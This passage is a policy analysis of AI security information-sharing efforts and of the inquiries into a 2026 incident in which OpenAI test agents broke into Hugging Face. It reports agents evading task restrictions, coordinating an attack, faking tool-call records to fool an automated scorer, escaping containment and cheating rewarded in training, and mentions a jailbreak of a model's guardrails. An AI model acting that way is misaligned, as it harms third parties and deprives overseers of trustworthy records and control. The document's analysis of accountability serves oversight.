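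Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with nearly 40 technology companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and SAP. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) noted that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the initial list. The reason is unclear. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, said that the major model developers needed to take part and that the industry needed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its instructions.

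A week later the alliance, by then more than 120 organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and affected organisations would be notified promptly. Reviews would cover the whole system, from the model to the people supervising it, and SAFE could then publish tests, recommended settings and rules for detecting similar incidents. SAFE would put learning ahead of blame and enforcement, but companies would keep their existing legal duties.

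SAFE comes closest to meeting the needs exposed by the July incident, because it covers near misses and would notify affected organisations. Krell expects near misses to provide the most valuable reports, because an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary never makes the news. But SAFE is still a draft, and without OpenAI, Anthropic and Google it would lack the companies whose tests produced several of the year's best-known incidents.

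Infrastructure operators also formed the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in May 2026, mainly to change how the United States plans for a major cyber crisis, according to Geller (2026) in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*.

The table compares the efforts as they stood in early December 2026.

| Effort | Members | Information shared | Legal protection | Authority | New money | Public results |
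|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's playbook | Companies and agencies that choose to take part | Attacks on AI systems and defences against them | Federal sharing law of 2015 | None over companies | None | A written procedure |
| AI-ISAC | Infrastructure sectors, as planned | AI threats | Presumably the 2015 law | None announced | Unclear | None visible |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers and infrastructure operators, mostly unnamed | Software flaws and repairs | Presumably the 2015 law | Existing government powers | None | Has begun receiving flaws; no figures |
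| Super Intelligence Force | Senior officials | Policy discussions and contacts with industry | None of its own | Reports to the president and his chief of staff | None announced | Three subcommittees, no adopted rule |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Model weaknesses, threats, dangerous capabilities | Agreement between members and the 2015 law | Over signatories only | From members | Little public detail |
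| SAFE | Open to the whole AI industry | Incidents and near misses | Confidentiality, in the draft | None | None announced | A draft |

### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August, a day after publishing its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI released "A call for collective action on cyber defense" (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*), an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. More than 100 organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Visa and Citigroup. They warned that such attacks would become far more common within months, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the most likely targets.

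The signatories asked organisations to make security an urgent task for their leaders and to fix their most serious weaknesses. They asked security companies to test products against current models and share what they know about threats, and they asked governments to coordinate and to pay for protecting essential services. The longest list of requests is for AI developers and covers access to models, funding for defenders, accountability for their own systems and help during live incidents.

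The letter contains no deadlines, spending pledges or measurable targets, as Axios noted in a report that Riley cites. The duties it lists are only requests, so a company could sign without changing anything. This is unfortunate for help during live incidents, because a developer could easily have made that request a commitment by publishing a telephone number and a response time. These would have helped Hugging Face in July more than additional signatures would.

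Even so, the letter makes it harder for its signatories to refuse such help. A bank negotiating with OpenAI or Anthropic can point to the company's signature when it asks for a duty officer and prompt access to logs.

### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The researchers had been testing unreleased models. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when.

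VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that these conversations had gone on in secret since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

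In December the companies said publicly that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and pose no immediate threat. They also said that the weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They did not name the affected algorithms, or publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses promptly.

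Telling the government first was sensible in this case. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own Copilot servers before announcing anything, but fixing a mathematical weakness requires every bank, browser and payment terminal that relies on the affected method to switch to another. That can take years, and published details would help attackers throughout that time. Organisations can also start switching without knowing which algorithm is weak, because the remedy is the same.

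The public announcement went much less well. On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a separate statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Neither the government nor the companies explained whether the discoveries only weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke a standard completely. Without that explanation, people online feared that banks were days or weeks from exposure, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

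Anthropic accidentally added to the confusion on 30 November, two days before the government's warning, when it announced a theoretical attack on some post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and the companies later explained that it was unrelated to the secret findings. But a reader could easily have concluded that both the old and new methods were failing. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week, and on 5 December the administration and the companies issued coordinated statements to calm people (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*).

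Officials and companies had been talking for months, long enough to agree on a joint announcement. VandeHei reports that the NSA published its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which may explain why they had no joint statement ready. With a short statement drafted in advance, they could have told banks how urgent the change was and confirmed that customers were safe for now, without naming an algorithm.

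Accounts differ on what the NSA asked for in return. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and adds that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. But on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The accounts may be partly compatible, for instance if the agency asked for limits on who did the research and the companies understood this as a pause.

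The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause. In it, they argue that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have a commercial interest in continuing, but their argument is strong because they found the weaknesses independently of each other, and a third laboratory could do the same.

The NSA also has mixed interests, because it breaks codes and could use a weakness that stays secret. Companies that report one have to trust the agency not to delay the warning for its own purposes. In this case, its public call to change methods quickly is evidence against such a delay.

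### Competition law and an expiring protection

Competitors who exchange information risk appearing to collude, so their lawyers may advise against it. American law largely removes this risk for ordinary security warnings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of an attack and defensive measures with each other and the government, protects them from lawsuits over such sharing, and exempts it from competition law. Companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

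But the Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods. Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, but a standoff over the law has lasted more than a year (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Infrastructure operators' associations argue that AI threats make renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). On 8 December, the White House was pressing regulators to encourage more voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Letting the Act's protection lapse that same week would undermine this effort.

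If the Act expires, companies could still share warnings. The competition authorities stated in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to break the law. But a cautious lawyer would have to review each exchange, and even a two-day delay would make many warnings useless.

Renewal would not cover everything that AI companies might want to discuss. Congress wrote the Act for threats to computer systems, so it suits a warning about a stolen access token much better than a developer's warning to rivals that its model can help someone design a pathogen. Joint decisions are riskier still. If two leading developers agreed to delay their next models until both had fixed a weakness, they would be restricting what customers could buy, even if the delay was in the public interest. Ferguson's seat on the Super Intelligence Force could be useful because the Federal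 Trade Commission enforces competition law and could publish examples of what companies may safely agree.

### Rivals, large companies and short-staffed agencies

Even with legal protection, companies may prefer to keep what they know to themselves. Software executive Yashin Manraj argues in *The AI Industry’s Security Challenge*, a commentary in MSSP Alert, that AI companies treat security knowledge as a competitive advantage and do not yet trust each other. He does not expect industry-wide cooperation soon and recommends smaller projects between companies that already trust each other, with a clear scope so that everyone knows what they are risking.

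This objection is stronger for some kinds of information than others. A provider with an unusually good filter has a reason to keep its design secret, but it can tell a competitor which outside address received stolen files without revealing how the filter works. Banks also compete for customers, and they have shared warnings of this kind since 1999.

The December statement shows that OpenAI and Anthropic can cooperate when they both need to. It is weaker evidence that they will share discoveries, because each company found the weaknesses itself and neither has said it gave its findings to the other. The Frontier Model Forum would provide better evidence if it published how many warnings its members exchanged each year and how quickly they acted on them.

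Some also fear that large companies will use these bodies to write rules that suit them. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives try to set industry standards before governments legislate. Nvidia's alliance was also arguing for access to capable open models while the administration considered restricting some of them. Nvidia offers open models and sells the chips that run them, so it would gain if the alliance's advice encouraged companies to use open models.

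SAFE's draft responds by proposing independent governance in which no single vendor can control the findings. Its backers have also invited outsiders to help write the rules. This is a good principle, but the final charter should state who pays the analysts and who can block publication. Small customers need representatives as well. The construction company will not send anyone to a working group, but a builders' association or an insurer could speak for it.

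Government bodies would face less commercial pressure but may lack the staff to use what they receive. CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025, and Gold Eagle has only existing resources to work with. But the June order directed the personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists by 1 August, and the budget office to check whether existing grants could support AI tools for finding flaws. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and personnel to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. If so, the government's best experts work in its most secretive agency, and small companies are unlikely to hear much from them.

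Companies could lend analysts to CISA or the promised AI-ISAC for a year at a time. This would be quicker than hiring, but an analyst lent by OpenAI should not handle a report about OpenAI.

### The proposal for an AI threat fusion centre

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre, which would bring together analysts and information from several organisations. An ISAC mainly circulates what its members have seen, whereas this centre would also handle secret intelligence. Intelligence agencies may know how a hostile state is trying to obtain or misuse AI, and developers know what their models can do and what suspicious users have asked them, so each needs the other's information to judge the danger well.

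Hersman's main example is the June dispute over a jailbreak that got around Fable 5's guardrails, which led the government to force Anthropic to withdraw that model and Mythos 5. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. It restored access on 30 June, 18 days later, after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which the two sides lacked shared facts and made up the rules as they went along.

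Hersman also argues that cyberattacks are the easier case because they are common and companies already have channels for unclassified warnings about them. Biological misuse is rare, the relevant intelligence is highly secret, and the government and AI companies have no established way to share it. Several research institutes have made similar proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the government to designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology has argued for giving developers national security intelligence.

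A fusion centre might well have shortened the June dispute, because government and company analysts could have tested the jailbreak together before anyone withdrew a product. But developers would hesitate to report a worrying capability if someone in the same centre could have their product taken off the market. The administration has already rejected or pulled back several models, and it is not clear why it keeps this oversight private (VandeHei).

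The centre would therefore need a rule similar to the one that protects pilots who report honest mistakes. The government could promise not to block a model solely because of a voluntary report unless the danger was immediate. It could not responsibly make that promise without the exception. The parties would also have to agree beforehand who decides whether a danger is immediate, or they would repeat the June argument even with better information.

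Most companies would never enter such a centre, because their staff lack security clearances. They would depend on its analysts to write an unclassified version of each warning and send it to an ISAC or a security firm. The analysts would have to remove the secret sources, just as an ISAC removes a victim's name, quickly enough for the construction company's security firm to block the attack.

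## The inquiries into OpenAI and the question of who was at fault

OpenAI admits that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but people disagree about whether the fault lies with the models, OpenAI's managers, its software supplier JFrog or Hugging Face's own defences. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, though none appears to have announced a finding by early December.

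### Four explanations of the same breach

The most obvious explanation is that the models were at fault. OpenAI had instructed the agents to attack each target only through one specified weakness, and the agents spent days looking for ways around this restriction. Wijk and colleagues report that 533 agents were active on the message board as the attack grew, and that more than 90% of them quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety lab Apollo Research, told Scientific American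 that AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent such behaviour and still can't. If Hobbhahn is right, better management at OpenAI might only have delayed a breakout.

Critics of the managers start from the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed or misjudged between May and July. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report about an even earlier warning. Months before the intrusion, two employees emailed executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper saw these messages, which make it hard for OpenAI to call the missing monitor an oversight.

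JFrog's package store, Artifactory, also failed more than once. On 26 June an agent submitted a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and Artifactory returned a valid one. After OpenAI blocked that route, agents found other flaws that JFrog did not know about, so no patch existed. But OpenAI acknowledges that agents built the first message board without exploiting any flaw, using credentials OpenAI had given them. OpenAI had also made a package store part of the barrier between the internet and agents it was testing for their ability to hack.

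Hugging Face's defences also had serious weaknesses. One of its servers opened a dataset that an agent had uploaded, followed a reference in it to the server's own settings, and returned the production credentials stored there. A second flaw let agents run commands. From one compromised server, they then obtained a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. A platform that lets the public upload datasets has to expect hostile ones. These weaknesses explain how far the agents got, but not why agents in an OpenAI test were attacking another company.

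### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, examine the agents' behaviour. The three reviewers agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. They spent six days at its offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. The reviewers say they marked every place where a removal mattered to their conclusions.

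They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

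This was far more than three people could read in six days, so the reviewers had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read and summarise most of the evidence. They report that Sol made errors they did not catch for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies by Sol but could not rule them out.

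Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents that were about to run out of time, and used them for experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but teach the group something.

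The attack grew out of the agents' attempt to deceive the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check their transcripts for cheating. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. At least 96 transcripts contain faked tool calls, where the transcript shows a different command from the one the agent ran. These were all small, obvious tests, but a subtler fake could have gone unnoticed.

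The reviewers agreed not to examine several things, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into other systems, and whether the company's investigation and planned changes were adequate. They also did not study how the behaviour arose in training. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls these limits "terrifying". Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong were surprised by the restrictions, though one pointed out that OpenAI had let the reviewers return for more data. The review is good evidence about what the agents did and why, but it provides almost no evidence about the managers because nearly everything they decided was outside its scope.

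### How OpenAI's own account compares

OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the review is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They came out on the same day and overlap surprisingly little.

| Question | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents reasoned and cooperated | Main subject | Shorter account, with statistics |
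| Warnings in May and June | Almost entirely outside the scope | Lists them, including the decision to let the run continue |
| How the behaviour arose in training | Outside the scope | Describes it, with examples |
| How far the agents got at Hugging Face | Sequence of events only | Detailed account |
| Whether the response was adequate | Outside the scope | OpenAI's own judgment |

The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their task. The last four rows of the OpenAI column are therefore based mainly on the company's own account, apart from what Hugging Face could confirm from its logs and whatever CrowdStrike checked.

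The two accounts also seem to conflict over manipulated records of tool use. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the reviewers found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if the monitors read different logs from the ones the reviewers received, but neither document explains whether they do. Investigators need to know, because the transcripts are the main evidence of what the agents did. The accounts agree that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and showed little or no sign of wanting to deceive people.

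OpenAI's most useful addition is its finding that training had rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was rewarded for the result. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs behind the incident, as did attempts to probe the surrounding systems. It is hard to blame the models alone, because OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded them for behaving this way.

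### The argument against "rogue agents"

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators should stop asking what the models intended. The paper summarises a report they wrote for Princeton University. The report treats the incident as one of "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. This enforcement perspective is unsurprising, since Nguyen and Meyer are former chief technologists of two federal consumer protection agencies.

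Nguyen and colleagues are concerned that the starting point of an investigation could affect whether a company is held liable. A company is usually liable for carelessness only if it could have foreseen the harm. If investigators start with the strange behaviour of the agents, the harm looks novel and unforeseeable, which helps the company's defence. If they start with what staff knew and decided, the harm looks much more familiar. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first observation by OpenAI staff on 26 May to the shutdown of the last version of the model on 29 July. They also note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. They call this telling, though it does not prove that the researchers were fired for raising those alarms.

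Fortune (2026) argues that talk of models "going rogue" is convenient for the companies that make them. The software engineer Haldar calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, and would prefer accounts in the dry style of a crash report.

The argument about the warnings is strong, because if staff had stopped the run on 27 June and kept such tests off until they understood the problem, the agents would not have been running when the attack on Hugging Face took place. However, one detail in Nguyen and colleagues' chronology is misleading. The entry for 27 June mentions the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, but the reviewers counted these on a second board that agents set up on 8 July. The on-call staff in June were looking at something smaller, so their decision, though still wrong, was less reckless than the chronology suggests.

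Nguyen and colleagues also go too far in writing that there is no evidence these agents could not be controlled. OpenAI could stop the agents by ending the tests, but it had much more trouble confining them while they ran. Agents were back on the internet two days after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three reviewers calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

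The attack on Hugging Face would not have happened if the models had given up on impossible tasks, or if OpenAI's managers had stopped the tests in time. Both explanations of the cause are therefore true, but it does not follow that the fault is shared equally. Courts expect more from the owner of a dog that has bitten people before, because the owner knows it may bite. Similarly, evidence that the models were hard to contain strengthens the case against the managers from the moment they learned of it. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) combine the two explanations well in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, treating alignment as an unsolved technical problem and concluding that the company's testing procedures should have allowed for it.

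### What the authorities have done

On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general warned OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. According to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), which led the group, they demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant documents and data, make sure no employee suffers for whistleblowing, and stop the tests that led to the intrusion until it can show it can run them responsibly.

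Preserving the evidence was the most urgent of these, because companies routinely delete old records. Courts can punish a company that destroys evidence once it expects a legal dispute, and a formal letter makes it harder for OpenAI to claim later that it did not expect one.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. Unlike the letter, a subpoena creates a legal duty to respond. California's attorney general has also served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, and Nguyen and colleagues list further inquiries in Montana and Florida.

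Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Other senators asked the company separate questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

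The FTC's investigation is broader. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency sent the demands on 14 October, and each is more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations.

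One of those organisations may be METR, which *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names as a subject of the investigation. It is unclear whether the FTC suspects METR of anything or only wants its evidence. Either way, AI companies considering outside reviewers will know that the government may ask for the reviewers' files.

Florida has gone furthest. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September the state's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. The closest thing to a decision came earlier that month, when a federal judge sent Florida's wider consumer protection suit against OpenAI back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). That order settled where the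 suit would be heard and did not address who was at fault for the intrusion.

Several of these inquiries rely on consumer protection law, which suits the case poorly. Such laws mainly prohibit companies from misleading or unfairly harming their customers. But the model that did most of the damage was not on sale, the main victim was another company, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. The FTC could find that OpenAI's marketing exaggerated its safety without establishing why the on-call staff let the June run continue.

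### Learning causes and assigning liability

Hawley's charge of recklessness depends on facts that OpenAI had voluntarily published two weeks earlier. Lawyers at OpenAI's competitors have presumably noticed this, which adds to the worry that penalties discourage disclosure.

The opposite danger is that a company escapes responsibility by being candid afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* proposes a new corporate offence because existing criminal law does not fit a break-in that no person intended. A threat of prosecution might well have made OpenAI's executives take the two employees' emails more seriously, but it would also have given them a strong reason to say nothing in August.

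In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an air crash but cannot fine anybody. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, handles penalties. Federal law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Courts can still use the facts its investigators collect, so a bereaved family can sue an airline, but it has to prove fault with its own experts.

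Airlines and manufacturers take part in NTSB investigations as "parties". They supply engineers who understand the aircraft, but lawyers and insurers are excluded. This gives the Board expertise it could not afford to employ. It also means that companies that may be at fault help examine the evidence, which is acceptable only because the Board controls the final conclusions.

The United States briefly had a similar body for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, founded in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts to study major incidents. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from breaking into government email accounts, and it criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. The independent finding largely ended the public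 argument over fault.

However, the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, no law kept its reports out of lawsuits, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies it might examine. It also depended entirely on the executive branch. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face 18 months later, no standing body was responsible for finding out why.

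A successor would need a law that gives it the power to demand records and protects its conclusions as the NTSB's are protected. It would also need access that METR did not have. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Congress could take years to create such a body, but companies could adopt parts of this approach by contract now.

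### What would reduce mutual blame

Log retention has the best evidence. In the intrusion that the review board studied, the State Department discovered the hackers because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs than the standard ones. Microsoft never established how the hackers had obtained a crucial signing key, partly because it had not kept the relevant records. It later gave customers more logs for free and extended its standard retention period from 90 to 180 days.

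In OpenAI's case, the first stray file dated from April and the full investigation began only in July, so a 30-day retention limit could have erased the early warnings. But the quality of the records caused more trouble than their age. Most transcripts had gaps, often because the agents' virtual computers had restarted. Some entries were fake, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the order of events. A useful agreement would therefore require a timestamp for every action, a copy of the records that agents cannot reach, and a minimum retention period of perhaps a year.

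A named lead investigator would have helped more. Hugging Face studied its own logs, OpenAI studied its own systems with CrowdStrike's help, and METR and Redwood studied transcripts that OpenAI selected. No independent team has published an analysis based on full access to both companies' evidence. The NTSB puts one person in charge of each investigation, and its long record is the main evidence that this works. The Drift breach is a smaller example, because Mandiant's findings probably helped Salesforce decide which of Salesloft's connections to restore.

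The companies would have to choose the investigator before an incident, or at least agree on a shortlist. Otherwise the company under suspicion chooses, as OpenAI did here. The investigator should also report to both companies at the same time and publish the conclusions without needing either one's approval. A company could ask for a trade secret to be removed, but a third party should decide whether it is one. Although these rules would not have stopped the agents any sooner, they would have produced an answer on whether OpenAI's response was adequate, which the METR and Redwood review had to leave out.

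The evidence is weaker for **a joint timeline before public claims**. The NTSB forbids parties to an investigation from releasing information about it without approval. This rule did not stop Tesla from publicly blaming the driver in a fatal crash, who had been using the company's driver-assistance system. The NTSB enforced the rule in 2018 by removing Tesla from the inquiry.

An agreed timeline would have prevented some confusion in the case of Hugging Face and OpenAI. For instance, OpenAI's first statement would have had to mention what the company had learned from Hugging Face. The two companies did cooperate on the technical timeline of 27 July, and perhaps as a result they have not argued in public about the main facts. But an agreed timeline has to go back to the first warning inside either company, because one that begins with the attack leaves out the most important evidence about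 fault. Agreeing on a timeline must also never delay a warning to others who may be in danger, so the rule should cover statements about causes but not urgent alerts.

**Contract terms on notice and indemnity** (a promise to cover another party's losses) could quickly settle who pays. OpenAI was already a customer of Hugging Face, so the two could have agreed that a customer whose agents attack the platform must report it within 24 hours of finding out and pay for the cleanup, whatever the cause. Hugging Face could then have been paid before they resolved any dispute over weak defences or JFrog's flaws. A cap on the payment and a requirement that Hugging Face regularly search for exposed access tokens would keep it from neglecting its own security.

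Such a clause would not cover companies that have no contract with the provider, and agents can attack those too. In July they also used the accounts of people who had probably never dealt with OpenAI's research department. A provider could cover them by publicly promising to notify and compensate anyone whose systems its test agents enter. There is little direct evidence from AI on whether such arrangements work, but the experience of American card payments is encouraging. From October 2015, the card networks' rules generally made a shop without a chip reader bear the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card. Shops adopted chip readers and counterfeit fraud fell sharply, although much of the fall was due to the chips themselves, and criminals moved to online fraud. A clear division of costs does not prevent a breach by itself, as Capital One's contract with Amazon shows.

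**Handling penalties separately from fact-finding** would do the most to bring out the missing facts. OpenAI has disclosed that its on-call staff advised against stopping the run on 27 June, but has not explained why. They may have lacked the authority to stop it, feared delaying a release, or thought that agents in a sandbox could do no harm. Each reason would require a different remedy. With several attorneys general and the FTC gathering evidence, a lawyer would tell those employees not to discuss their reasons.

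An investigator could interview employees if the law kept their statements out of damages suits and barred their employer from punishing them for honest answers. Similar protections have worked in aviation, though they developed over decades around a public agency that pilots and airlines trust. A private contract cannot give the same protection, because it does not bind prosecutors or the FTC. Until a law provides it, companies can at least promise not to punish their staff, as the attorneys general demanded in August.

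The protection should cover only what people tell the investigator. The two employees' emails existed long before any investigation, so the FTC could still demand them from OpenAI and use them to decide whether its executives had been reckless.
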